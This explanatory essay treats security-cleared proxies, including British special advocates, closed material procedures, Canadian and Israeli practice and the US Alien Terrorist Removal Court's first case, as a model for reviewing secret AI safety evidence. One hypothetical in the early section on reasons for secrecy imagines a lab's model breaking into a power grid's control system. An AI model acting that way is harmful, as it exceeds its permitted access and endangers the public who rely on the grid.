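# Cleared proxy advocates and the review of secret AI safety information

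## Secret information and the people cleared to see it for others

A cleared proxy is a person or body allowed to see secret information in order to speak, check or decide for people who are not. In a British closed material procedure, for example, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents someone in the parts of a court case which that person may not attend. Legislators on intelligence committees do similar work for voters, as do judges who rule in private on surveillance requests.

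These arrangements all address cases where a decision affects many people, or a few people gravely, and nobody can safely publish the evidence for it. The agency or company that holds the evidence and controls access to it, here called the secret-holder, also has an interest in the outcome. For example, a ministry wants its deportation order upheld, or a firm wants to sell its product. Publishing the evidence could do harm, but letting the secret-holder judge its own case would leave it unchecked. A proxy is a compromise between the two, and how well it works depends heavily on who picks the proxy and whether the proxy can say no.

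The question now arises for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, because some of the evidence about those systems is becoming secret. In June 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reported that President Trump had signed an order creating classified benchmarks for advanced models. People without clearance have to rely on someone with it to read the results.

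### Three reasons for secrecy

National security, commercial confidentiality and danger from the content itself are separate reasons for withholding information. People often confuse them, which obscures who controls the secret and whom its release would hurt.

The US government protects national security information by classifying it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets* defines classified information as information that the executive branch has designated as "not subject to public discussion". President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) set the rules for classification. Officials could classify only information that the government owned or controlled, or that was produced for it, and only if they could identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. They marked it Top Secret if they expected "exceptionally grave damage",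 Secret for "serious damage" and Confidential for lesser damage. They also had to set an end date, normally no more than 25 years away, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

Commercial confidentiality protects an owner's advantage over competitors. The owner decides what to withhold, needs no official finding of harm, and bears most of the loss if the secret gets out. Courts have long made allowances for such secrets. In *Al Rawi*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Mance recalled a 1913 judgment accepting that a court might sit in private in a dispute over a secret process, because publicity would "destroy the subject-matter". Obama's order formally barred officials from classifying information in order to restrain competition.

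Information can also be dangerous because of its content, regardless of who owns the document. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. From here on, "hazardous information" means true information whose spread could cause serious harm, such as a method of attack. A university laboratory or a company can come to hold it without any government involvement, and it may be just as dangerous after 25 years.

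Bostrom's catalogue has a counterpart to each ground for secrecy, though the match is rough because he was classifying harms, not legal regimes. "Enemy hazard" is the risk that information strengthens an adversary, and "intellectual property hazard" is the risk that a rival firm obtains it. "Development hazard" is the risk that progress in a field creates dangerous capabilities, regardless of who is competing.

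Some of his other distinctions affect what a proxy can safely report. A data hazard comes from specific details, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a known but especially potent idea and so spares an adversary a long search. These hazards complicate the usual remedy, the gist, which is a summary of secret material that is safe to release. In a terrorism case, a gist can often leave out the informant's name and still convey the allegation, but a one-sentence summary of a new attack method may give away the dangerous part.

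One file can fall under all three headings. Suppose a lab records how its model broke into the control system of a power grid. The record may reveal how the lab trains its models, show others how to carry out the attack, and matter to national defence. Under the 2009 order, however, officials could classify it only if the government owned it, controlled it or had it produced, however dangerous it was. Otherwise the lab would be withholding it on its own authority, and outsiders could not tell whether it did so out of caution or to protect its trade secrets. Bostrom cautioned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A proxy would therefore need to separate the dangerous pages from the merely valuable or embarrassing ones before considering the decision itself.

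### Clearance and the missing opponent

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Eligibility was one of three conditions for access under the 2009 order. The head of an agency, or someone that official designated, had to find the person eligible, and the person also had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for a task. For the most sensitive programmes, the order allowed an agency head to restrict access within the office that oversees the classification system to that office's director and one other employee, and in extreme cases to the director alone.

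Clearance thus gives the secret-holder some influence over who checks it. A company that holds hazardous information outside the classification system has even more freedom, because it can choose its own reviewers and write the confidentiality agreement they sign, unless a law provides otherwise.

Common-law courts test evidence by letting each side challenge the other's, which a party cannot do when the evidence is kept secret from it. The person with the most to lose is often the one who can spot a mistake. A man accused of attending a meeting in March may be able to prove that he was in hospital, but only if somebody tells him about the meeting. Barak-Erez and Waxman, in *Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions*, write that withholding evidence from suspects contradicts a basic tenet of the adversarial process. The problem arises even when officials are honest. Lord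 Mance observed in *Al Rawi* that it is wrong to assume that the executive never errs, or that the material it wants to withhold necessarily helps its case.

That case was a damages claim against the British state, whose lawyers wanted to show secret material to the judge and a special advocate but not to the claimants. Lord Kerr called the special advocate a "distinctly second best" route to a just outcome, because the advocate's challenge to the evidence stays theoretical and abstract. He also argued that under the existing rules, a government could not use a document it kept out of the trial, so it had good reason to disclose as much as it could in its own defence. If it could instead show the judge everything in a closed hearing, it would be tempted to claim that all of it concerned national security. This argument implies that having a proxy available can increase secrecy.

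Lord Mance took a different view of cases where a court may find that it cannot try a claim at all without the secret material. A claimant who would otherwise get no hearing might prefer a closed one with a special advocate, and he saw no reason to refuse that choice. Lord Kerr had "grave misgivings" about consent given under the threat of getting no hearing. Much of the disagreement about cleared proxies is about what to compare them with. A proxy is a poor substitute for disclosure but a considerable improvement on letting the secret-holder decide alone, and people often dispute which of the two it replaces.

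### The misuses of secrecy and "transitive trust"

In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Ashley Deeks (2020) identifies four ways the executive can misuse secrecy. Officials can hide unlawful acts, such as spying on political enemies. They can hide poor or controversial policies, and Deeks gives the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records as a possible example. They can hide incompetence, including wrong or inadequate intelligence. They can also avoid having to justify a decision to Congress or the public.

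Avoiding justification is the easiest of these to overlook, because it requires no wrongdoing. An official may sincerely believe in a programme and still prefer not to argue for it. Secrecy can also conceal incompetence, and Deeks points out that it can cause errors too, since fewer people can press the decision-maker for an explanation. A proxy who looks only for illegality would miss most of these problems.

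Obama's order forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Deeks reads such a prohibition as a sign that officials had done so. Enforcement stayed largely inside the government. Cleared people who thought a classification improper could challenge it and appeal to a panel of senior officials from departments including Defense, State and Justice. An agency head who lost could appeal to the President. Outsiders could request the release of a document, but they first had to know enough to ask for it.

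Deeks uses the term "secrecy surrogates" for those who check secret government on behalf of a public that cannot do so itself. The familiar ones in the United States are congressional committees, federal courts, and whistleblowers and leakers. She adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, which can push back only while the executive needs their help. The term is broader than "cleared proxy", which means someone given authorised access in order to carry out checks or speak on behalf of people without it. That excludes leakers, who have no permission to pass secrets on, and foreign allies, which look at American intelligence for their own purposes.

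Deeks also discusses the legal scholar David Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so outsiders cannot ask about it. Letting in more people, and people of different kinds, makes the secret shallower while the information stays classified. Pozen expects decisions made under shallow secrecy to be better reasoned because they must withstand more discussion. Deeks shares his preference for shallow secrecy, but she concedes that unclassified evidence about what surrogates achieve is hard to obtain and calls her conclusions tentative. Anyone who wants to measure how well a cleared proxy performs faces the same problem.

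A proxy lets the public trust a decision indirectly, by trusting whoever reviewed the secret reasons for it. Deeks calls this "transitive trust" in *Secret Reason-Giving* and gives the example of a person whose assets the US government has frozen for classified reasons. The government gives its reasons to a court. The owner cannot read them, so she can accept the decision as legitimate only if she trusts the court to evaluate them for her. Congress has the same role as the court when it hears secret reasons that voters cannot.

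Deeks points out that the arrangement can fail even when the surrogate is honest and capable, because the surrogate may accept a reason that the people it represents would have rejected. For example, a court may be satisfied that an action is legal, while the public would have asked whether it was right.

Another weakness is that an outsider who learns only that a secret request was approved cannot tell whether the proxy screens out bad requests. Suppose that ten of every hundred requests deserve refusal (the figures are invented). If the proxy approves everything, 10% of approved requests are bad, the same share as with no proxy. If the proxy catches half of the bad requests and passes all the good ones, five of 95 approved requests are bad, or about 5%. Even a long record of approvals is ambiguous, because a lax proxy and a careful secret-holder would both produce one.

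### Four kinds of cleared proxy

JUSTICE, a British legal charity, listed several origins of the special advocate, including the devil's advocate, the amicus curiae (an adviser to a court who is not a party to the case), the lawyers who worked for Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee, and a public interest monitor in the Australian state of Queensland. Modern proxies differ at least as much as these did, which is easy to miss when all their work is called "oversight".

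An advocate for an excluded party argues for a particular person or group that is not allowed to see the evidence. An adviser to a court helps the judges and owes no duty to either side. An elected overseer examines secret activity on behalf of voters. A body that can refuse permission decides whether the activity may go ahead. Five questions distinguish these roles, applied here to one example of each.

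| | Advocate for an excluded party | Adviser to a court | Elected overseer | Body that can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | British special advocate | Amicus in a US surveillance court | US congressional intelligence committee | US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
| **Whom does it serve?** | The person shut out of the hearing | The court | Voters | The public, by applying the law |
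| **Who appoints it?** | A government law officer | The court | Leaders in the legislature | The Chief Justice |
| **What does it see?** | The closed material in the case | Material the court considers relevant | What the executive reports or the committee can extract | The government's application and supporting facts |
| **Whom may it talk to?** | The excluded person, but after reading closed material only with the court's permission | The court and the government's lawyers | Cleared colleagues; the public only in unclassified terms | The government and reviewing courts; the public through declassified opinions |
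| **What can it do?** | Challenge evidence and argue for disclosure | Argue and inform | Question, report, legislate and vote on money | Refuse, so that the surveillance may not lawfully proceed |

The harshest restriction in the table is on communication. Before reading the closed material, a special advocate can ask the excluded person anything but does not yet know what to ask. After reading it, the advocate needs the court's permission to contact that person or their ordinary lawyers, according to the study guide PastPaperHero. The advocate may therefore never get to ask the man with the hospital alibi the question that would have cleared him.

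Access also varies among proxies of the same kind. US law requires the executive to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but a president can limit notice of a covert action to a few members by giving written reasons. The surveillance court's access is more secure, because the government must supply facts to get the order it needs. When an application raises a new legal issue, the court's rules also require the government to submit a written legal argument.

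A court that hears only the government's side has to find the weaknesses in an application by itself, even if it has the power to refuse. This is a reason to pair the deciding body with an adviser or advocate who argues the other side. Countries divide this work differently. Barak-Erez and Waxman contrast the special advocates of Britain and Canada with Israel's "judicial management" model, in which the judge probes the secret evidence.

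## How a special advocate works in a closed court

Britain created special advocates after losing a deportation case. In 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India on national security grounds, and the government detained him while he fought the decision. He had no right of appeal. An advisory panel considered his case in private, gave him only an outline of the grounds and did not let him bring a lawyer, and the Home Secretary was free to ignore its advice. By the time the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), he had spent six years in custody. The court accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but held that ministers could not escape judicial control just by invoking national security. It cited Canada as evidence that a court could protect intelligence and still test it, through a security-cleared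 lawyer who cross-examined witnesses in the person's absence. (The judges credited Canada's Federal Court with this practice, which in fact belonged to a watchdog, the Security Intelligence Review Committee.)

Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears appeals against deportation on security grounds. It can consider closed material, which is evidence that the judges and a special advocate see but the person appealing and the public do not. Later Acts extended the arrangement to other kinds of case. The most contested were control orders, introduced in 2005, which allowed the Home Secretary to impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects who had not been convicted.

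An Act of Parliament authorised the secrecy in all of these cases. *Al Rawi* tested whether judges could allow it on their own authority in an ordinary damages claim, brought by former Guantánamo Bay detainees. The government settled with the men in 2010, but the Supreme Court still decided the question in 2011 and held that any such change was a matter for Parliament.

Parliament made the change in the Justice and Security Act 2013. The former judge Sir Duncan Ouseley set out the government's reasons in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), his review of the Act's first five years. Ministers presented the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". They complained that they were paying to settle claims they might have won, because their defence relied on documents they could not safely disclose.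 They also wanted courts to rule on serious allegations against the intelligence services, since the public tended to read a settlement as an admission.

### The procedure, step by step

The 2013 Act applies to civil cases in the higher courts and excludes criminal ones. The Supreme Court has read that exclusion fairly broadly. Abdul Hakim Belhaj, who was rendered to Libya, challenged a decision not to prosecute an individual over the rendition. The court held that his challenge counted as criminal, so no closed procedure was available.

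The process starts with an application for a declaration that a party may ask to withhold secret material in the case. A minister usually applies, but the other parties and the court itself may also do so. The judge must be satisfied that someone in the case would normally have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a declaration would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice". The material need not be central to the dispute. Judges have rejected the argument that a closed procedure is inherently unfair and so can never meet the second test, reasoning that Parliament must have thought otherwise. Judges may refuse a declaration even when both tests are met, but Ouseley found that none had done so.

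A declaration only makes later arguments about particular documents possible. A government law officer (the Attorney General, in England and Wales) can appoint a special advocate in time to contest the declaration. Often there are two, one senior and one junior. Before reading anything secret, they can meet the excluded party and that party's ordinary lawyers, whom British courts call open representatives.

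The next step is disclosure, one of the most important parts of the advocate's job. The government gives all the relevant material to the court and the advocate, and explains why it wants to withhold parts of it from the excluded party, who receives the rest. The advocate then lists the withheld passages that the advocate thinks could safely be disclosed, and the government responds to each. The advocate and the government settle many items by negotiation, for example by blacking out a name, rephrasing a sentence or agreeing on a gist. The judge rules on any remaining items, often point by point at the hearing.

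Even when the advocate argues for disclosure, the judge must let the government withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security. The court rules do not provide for weighing that damage against the excluded party's need to know. A separate provision of the Act protects fairness by preserving the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

If the judge rules that a document should be disclosed, the government can still refuse. The judge can then stop the government from relying on the document or, if it would have helped the other side, order the government to abandon a point or make a concession. The government told Ouseley that it had never refused to disclose a document after such a ruling.

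Once disclosure is complete, the judge must reconsider whether the declaration still serves justice, and can revoke it. No review had led to a revocation by the time Ouseley reported, though he thought the prospect of one might have influenced how both sides approached disclosure.

The trial then has open and closed parts. The excluded party, the open representatives and the public leave the courtroom during the closed parts, when the advocate can cross-examine witnesses, produce evidence and make submissions. Advocates also submit written arguments that the excluded party never sees. In October 2025 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025), which drafts the court rules, was preparing to codify this practice under the name "Special Advocate Position Statement".

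At the end of the case, the judge writes an open judgment for everyone and, where necessary, a closed one for the government and the advocate. The government has five days to object to passages in the open judgment before the excluded party receives it. No rule gives the advocate a matching right to have closed passages moved into the open judgment, but judges consider such requests. An excluded party who loses may therefore have to decide whether to appeal without knowing all the reasons for the decision. The advocate can ask the court for permission to advise them on whether an appeal is worth bringing, but Ministry of Justice reviewer Ouseley noted that courts do not routinely grant it.

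### Public interest immunity

Before 2013, a government that wanted to keep a document out of an ordinary civil case had to claim public interest immunity. A minister certified that disclosure would harm the public interest, and the judge weighed that harm against the needs of justice. If the claim succeeded, neither side could use the document, and the judge had to decide the case as though it did not exist.

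The courts had held that ministers had a duty to claim public interest immunity for national security material, so ministers could not waive it just because a document would help them win. Even supporters of the system often acknowledged that courts had never ordered the release of such material after weighing the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.

The difference is clearest when the secret file contains evidence for both sides. Suppose a man sues the government, alleging that British officers helped a foreign agency to torture him. One secret telegram shows that the officers supplied questions for his interrogators. Another shows that they protested when they heard how he was being treated. Under public interest immunity, neither side can use either telegram. The man has to prove his claim without his best evidence, and the government, which has to defend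 itself without its own, may well decide to pay him to settle.

In a closed material procedure, the judge reads both telegrams. The special advocate can use the damaging one against the government, so the man may win because of a document he will never see. He may also lose because of the other telegram, even if he could have shown that the protest it records came weeks after the torture ended.

The closed procedure weakens the government's incentive to disclose, which Lord Kerr described in *Al Rawi*, and shifts much of the risk of error to the person excluded from the hearing. The case for the procedure is stronger when the secret documents would help the claimant, because under public interest immunity he could not use them either. Where the government is the accuser, as in a deportation, immunity could leave it without a case.

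Under the 2013 Act, the minister must consider immunity before a court makes a declaration, but does not have to try it first. A court can also consider a "confidentiality ring", in which a party's own lawyers read the documents and promise not to tell their client what they say. When Ouseley reported, judges had not used one for national security material under the Act, and he thought their reasons compelling. The hearing would still be private, and the client still could not instruct the lawyers on the evidence. The lawyers might give something away under pressure, or by falling silent at the wrong moment. They would also need high-level vetting, which could embarrass any who failed it.

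### The bar on contact

Under rule 82.11 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (2016), a special advocate needs permission to contact the excluded party or the open representatives once the government has served the secret material. Where there are two advocates, one can delay reading the file to keep talking to the excluded party while the other starts on it, but the two then cannot discuss what is in it.

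The rule headed *Special advocate* (2016) still lets the excluded party write to the advocate through a lawyer at any time. The advocate may reply only to acknowledge receipt, unless the court directs otherwise.

An advocate who wants to ask the excluded party a question has to submit the proposed wording to the court, which passes it to the government, and the government can object. Advocates have good reason to ask sparingly, because each request shows the government which point in the evidence looks weak before the advocate knows whether the excluded party has an answer to it.

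The bar exists because a question can reveal as much as a statement. For example, a man who is asked where he was on a particular evening learns that someone has reported on that evening.

Ordinary lawyers take instructions from their clients and tell them what they learn about the case, and a dissatisfied client can dismiss them. A special advocate with the same duties would have to breach either those duties or the secrecy rules as soon as they opened the file. The Act therefore provides that the advocate represents the party's interests without being responsible to the party. This frees the advocate to argue points that the excluded party cannot know about. But the excluded party cannot tell a good advocate from a poor one, and JUSTICE listed lack of accountability among the limitations of the role.

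Suppose the informant in the earlier example reports that the man met three other people in a flat on the evening of 14 March and agreed to send money to a terrorist group. The man was in hospital at the time. The Home Secretary wants to restrict his movements because of this report, but the open papers accuse him only of supporting extremism.

The man denies everything when he first meets the advocate. The advocate can ask him to account for the whole year, but neither of them knows which evening matters, so he may not think to mention a short hospital stay. The advocate learns the date only after reading the secret report, and by then is not allowed to ask him about it.

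The advocate can still use the file to challenge the report, by asking whether the informant was paid or had a grudge, and whether anything else in the government's papers puts the man somewhere else. These questions may weaken the informant's account, but they would not reveal the hospital stay unless an official had happened to record it.

The advocate can also press for a gist that includes the date. The Home Secretary will object that only four people were supposedly in the flat. If the man was there, he can work out from the date that one of three people informed on him, and that person may be in danger. If he was not there, he can learn much less about the informant from the date, and he can use it to prove his innocence. The judge has to decide how much to reveal before knowing whether he was there.

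There may be a way round this. Courts sometimes approve questions that direct a person to an issue without exposing the source, so the judge might let the advocate ask the man where he was between February and April. His own lawyers could also send in his diary and medical records without being asked, hoping the advocate will notice something useful. Whether he gets a fair hearing would then depend on how wide a question the judge allows, or on what his lawyers think to send.

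### How much the person must be told

The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *A v United Kingdom* in February 2009. The applicants were foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the attacks of September 2001. The court held that a special advocate could make up for the lack of full disclosure only if the detainee knew enough to give the advocate effective instructions. For example, the court said, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates could answer with an alibi or an innocent explanation, even if the government kept the evidence and its source secret. If the open case consisted only of general assertions, and the secret evidence was decisive, the hearing would be unfair.

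The court then considered each detainee separately. It found that the open allegations against some had been detailed enough, but it ruled in favour of four others. Two of the four knew the government accused them of raising money for terrorism, but had not seen the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The other two faced little more than a general allegation that they belonged to extremist groups.

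Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling to control orders in *AF (No 3)*. The government had argued that a judge could sometimes do without disclosure if the secret case was so strong that nothing the suspect said could change the outcome. Lord Phillips answered that judges often cannot be sure of that. The Home Secretary needed only reasonable suspicion for a control order, and facts that look suspicious may have an innocent explanation that only the suspect can supply. Lord Hoffmann thought the European ruling was wrong and feared it might destroy the control order system, but he considered himself bound to follow it.

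After *AF (No 3)*, a suspect facing such restrictions must receive enough information about the allegations to instruct his representatives, including the special advocate, even if releasing it would damage national security. The government can avoid releasing it only by dropping the allegation, which may mean losing the case. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's control order rather than disclose what the ruling required. For the man in hospital, a bare accusation of supporting extremism would clearly not be enough. A gist giving the month and nature of the meeting probably would be, and his lawyers could reply with a discharge letter.

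He would have a weaker claim to that gist in other kinds of case. Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after the police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued the Home Office for discrimination, and it used closed material in its defence. The Supreme Court held in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011) that he had no absolute right to a gist, because his liberty was not at stake and he was seeking compensation from an employer that had to vet its staff. Lord Kerr dissented because he had grave doubts about any trial in which one side does not know the other's case.

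Most litigation under the 2013 Act is closer to *Tariq* than to *AF*, because the excluded party is usually the one suing. The Ministry of Justice report found that courts had commonly held that the *AF* standard does not apply to such claimants, while stressing that the amount of disclosure depends on the facts. The man would be entitled to the substance of the allegation if the informant's mistake led the government to restrict his movements, but he might not be if he later sued over the harm it caused him.

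### Canada and Israel

Until 2007, Canadian Federal Court judges reviewed secret evidence alone when the government used a "security certificate" to detain and remove a foreigner it considered a threat. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down this procedure in *Charkaoui* (2007), holding that even a careful judge could not make up for the missing party, because only that person might know what was wrong with the evidence. The court gave Parliament a year to find a substitute. It pointed to British special advocates and the Security Intelligence Review Committee's lawyers as possible models, and Parliament chose special advocates.

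As in Britain, a Canadian special advocate who has read the secret material needs the judge's permission to communicate with anyone about the case. In *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the new system but told judges to grant that permission generously, refusing it only if the government shows a real, rather than speculative, risk that the contact would reveal something harmful. The court also required that the person be told at least enough to answer the case and to instruct both the ordinary lawyers and the special advocate. If the government cannot safely disclose that much, it must withdraw the evidence concerned.

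The committee's lawyers once had even more freedom. They could keep questioning a complainant after reading the secret file, as long as they took care not to reveal what prompted the questions. This suggests that secrets can be protected without a complete break in contact, although a complete break is the simplest rule to enforce.

In *Harkat*, the court also declined to give intelligence sources the near-absolute protection that Canadian law gives police informers. Parliament responded in 2015 by creating a statutory privilege for intelligence sources, which makes it harder for a special advocate to test their accounts.

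Israel still relies mainly on the judge. When the state detains someone as a security threat without a criminal trial, the judge reads the secret file and questions security officials about it without the detainee or defence lawyer present. Barak-Erez and Waxman call this judicial management. It has one advantage over the British system, which is that the person who reads the secret file can still talk to the detainee. For example, a judge who has read an informant's claim that a man was at a flat in March can ask him in court about his movements that spring, then check his answer against the file.

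Under the Israeli model, the judge has to construct the detainee's defence and then rule on it, which is the disadvantage that troubled the Canadian court. No opposing lawyer challenges the officials or concentrates on finding gaps in the file, and the judge has other cases to hear. The model therefore depends more than the others on how much time and scepticism the individual judge brings to the file.

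### The US Alien Terrorist Removal Court

The United States adopted a version of the special advocate in 1996, when Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to use classified evidence to deport foreigners accused of terrorism. Nobody used the court for the next 30 years.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General applies in secret to one of the court's five judges, who decides whether there is probable cause that the person is an "alien terrorist" and that an ordinary deportation case would endanger national security. If so, the court holds a public hearing, at which the government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The judge examines any classified evidence in private. The government must write an unclassified summary of that evidence, and the judge must decide whether the summary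 is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense".

If the government fails twice to produce an adequate summary, the case normally ends. The judge can let it continue only after finding that the person's presence in the country and the release of the summary would each likely cause death, serious injury or serious and irreparable harm to national security. The law then gives lawful permanent residents a "special attorney", a security-cleared lawyer who reads the evidence and challenges its truthfulness in private. Other foreigners get neither a summary nor a special attorney.

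A British special advocate reads the closed material from the beginning and helps decide what the gist will contain. By contrast, under the U.S. Code's *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2023) as worded, an American special attorney comes in after the attempt at a summary has failed. If the judge approves a summary, the statute does not provide for anyone acting on the person's behalf to check whether the evidence supports the summary.

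The American ban on communication is narrower but has a much harsher penalty. The special attorney may talk to the person, but disclosing the classified information to that person or their other lawyers is punishable by a fine or 10 to 25 years in prison. A special attorney could in theory ask the man in the example about his spring, but few lawyers would risk it, because the wording of the question could reveal classified information.

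In *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, Steve Vladeck recalls that he and fellow law professor David Cole suggested in a 2014 book chapter that the court might be a useful illustration of the "cleared counsel" approach. The Justice Department filed the court's first application on 15 July 2026, finally putting the approach to the test. The respondent was Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan who had lived in the United States as a permanent resident since 2018. The government alleged that she had supported a plan by her son and son-in-law for a mass shooting on Election Day in 2024. Both men had pleaded guilty to terrorism offences, but prosecutors had not charged her with any crime.

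The FBI arrested her in Texas on 28 July, and she appeared in court in Washington two days later. Beck (2026) described the hearing in *Dispatch*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. Chief Judge Joan Ericksen asked the government's lawyer three times to explain the allegations in plain English, and the lawyer eventually read out most of an unclassified summary a few paragraphs long. The defence argued that the summary was inadequate and the court unconstitutional, and said the Justice Department would not let it see the classified evidence.

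During the hearing Judge Ericksen formally appointed the federal public defender's office to represent Haji Zada. One of the office's two lawyers on the case already held a security clearance. They were Haji Zada's ordinary lawyers, so the dispute was over something like a confidentiality ring, which British judges have avoided. Ericksen said she had in mind the procedure for classified evidence in American criminal trials, where cleared defence lawyers can often read documents that their clients may not. She would presume that the defenders could see the evidence, and would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. The government's lawyer pointed to the provision that allows a case to proceed without a summary, and Ericksen told the government to put its argument in writing.

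NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S. in a Secret Deportation Case* reported that the government still would not hand over classified evidence without a court order, and that the defenders complained of going into a hearing on her detention "completely blind". Their motion, quoted by Law & Crime, asked that cleared counsel at least be able to review the evidence. On 10 August Ericksen postponed the hearing. She ordered the government to set out all the unclassified facts it relied on, and to list each classified item separately, explaining why showing it to the defence lawyers would endanger national security.

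One of the government's public allegations shows how much a specific claim can help the defence. The Justice Department said that Haji Zada had signed a contract to sell the family house, supposedly to help pay for the attack. NOTUS found that the family still owned the house. It also reported that defence lawyers in the earlier criminal case said the claim came from online messages by her son-in-law, who later told the FBI that the messages were false. She might still have signed a contract. But the government had named a house and a transaction, so outsiders could look for contrary evidence, which they could not do for the evidence it kept classified.

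On 17 August, the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026) set a new hearing on her release for 27 August and postponed the constitutional questions until both sides had briefed them. The 1996 law allowed release on conditions, but Ericksen had been unable to identify any court agency with the authority to supervise them.

The hearing never took place. *Order Continuing Release Hearing* (Ericksen, 2026) postponed it on 20 August at the request of both sides. According to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026), court filings from the same day show that Haji Zada conceded she was an "alien terrorist", waived her right to challenge her detention and agreed to deportation. The judge ordered her removal that day, and the government agreed not to use the admission in criminal proceedings. The Justice Department announced on 11 September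 that it had deported her to Afghanistan.

Her lawyers said they had never been allowed to review the evidence, and that her consent did not endorse the court's legitimacy. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the outcome "a win for national security and the rule of law". There is no public sign that the judge designated a special attorney. The case ended without a ruling on whether the summary was adequate, whether cleared defence lawyers may read the classified evidence, or whether the court itself is constitutional.

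## What special advocates have and have not achieved

The Alien Terrorist Removal Court has handled one case in 30 years. Britain has a larger record. Its government reported 54 applications for a closed material procedure in the first five years of the Justice and Security Act 2013. Sir Duncan Ouseley's review covered those years, and 33 special advocates sent him a joint account of their work. Ouseley and the advocates agreed on many of the facts but often disagreed about what to conclude from them.

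### Ouseley's verdict

Parliament had told ministers to commission the review as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018. Ministers appointed Ouseley in February 2021 and asked him to review how the Act had worked, but not whether Parliament should have passed it. He took written evidence, put further questions to the government and the advocates' support office, and read both closed and open judgments. The special advocates compiled most of his list of 52 cases. The cases from England and Wales included 17 damages claims, all but one about British conduct abroad, and 19 judicial reviews, which are challenges to the lawfulness of official decisions. Most of the others came from Northern Ireland, where several claims concerned informers accused of taking part in crimes.

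Ouseley concluded in the Ministry of Justice report that the Act had met its main objective "for both sides". He thought almost every case would otherwise have stalled, or been settled because the government could not use evidence it needed. He saw no sign that ministers had invoked national security merely to hide misconduct. He had been a judge in the system he was reviewing, and he cited one of his own rulings in his conclusions.

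Ouseley's best example of the procedure helping a claimant is a case brought by Campaign Against Arms Trade. The pressure group challenged the licensing of British arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Courts presume that officials have acted properly until someone shows otherwise, and Ouseley found that the group could not have overcome this presumption without the closed material, which it was not allowed to see. Martin Chamberlain, the group's barrister, also thought it would probably have lost without a closed procedure, because a public interest immunity claim would "almost certainly" have kept the material out of the case. It is harder to judge how much the special advocates' arguments contributed, because they made them in closed hearings.

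The record is less favourable on damages claims, which ministers had wanted to fight instead of settling. The government defended none of the claims on Ouseley's list to trial, and nearly all of them settled. The special advocates argued that the Act had therefore missed its purpose. Ouseley called this "a significant over-simplification", because the parties could now settle on a better-informed basis. He may be right about the settlements, although their terms are confidential, but the public still did not get the rulings that ministers had said it needed.

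### Settling without the advocate

The government's lawyers and the special advocate are better informed than the excluded party, but the advocate usually has no part in the settlement. Ouseley noticed that damages claims tended to settle after the argument over disclosure had finished but before the excluded party received anything new. By then the government knows what the judge will see and what it may have to reveal.

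In the torture claim described earlier, the government's negotiators would have read both secret telegrams, neither of which the claimant's lawyers would have seen. The special advocate would have read them too, but the government routinely objected to advocates attending mediation, where the parties try to settle with a neutral person's help. The advocates also said that officials often blocked their messages about the merits of a case, especially messages that were optimistic about the claimant's chances.

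Ouseley saw "potential for unfairness" here. He recommended that advocates attend mediation if the excluded party's lawyers wanted them there, so that the advocates could privately challenge the government's account of its case. He also saw no objection to advocates saying in general terms, without giving reasons, whether an offer was acceptable.

He noted several times that claimants' own lawyers had not raised these problems. None of those in England and Wales had responded to his request for evidence. We can infer little about settlements from their silence, since a lawyer who has not read the closed file cannot tell whether an offer reflects its contents.

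### Disclosure, witnesses and support

The bar on contact makes early disclosure especially valuable. The advocates complained that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents at first and leave the advocates to propose what could be released. This left the excluded party with less to comment on before the bar took effect. Later messages needed clearance, and the advocates said their comments often arrived after the deadline they were meant to help with.

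The government also complained that advocates increasingly used requests to communicate to try to get closed material disclosed, and that each request took time to check. Ouseley said he could not decide who was at fault. He recommended official guidance to encourage as much disclosure as possible, as early as possible.

Special advocates may call witnesses, but they described this power as largely illusory. Ouseley found that they had used it in one case, when they called experts for claimants who said they had been British informants in Afghanistan, and the claimants lost. He knew of no case in which anyone other than an expert had testified for a claimant in a closed hearing. A nurse who treated the man with the hospital alibi, for example, would be hard to call if nobody could tell her what the dispute was about. Ouseley pointed out that advocates did cross-examine government witnesses,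 and that closed hearings often depended on matters the claimant could have said nothing useful about.

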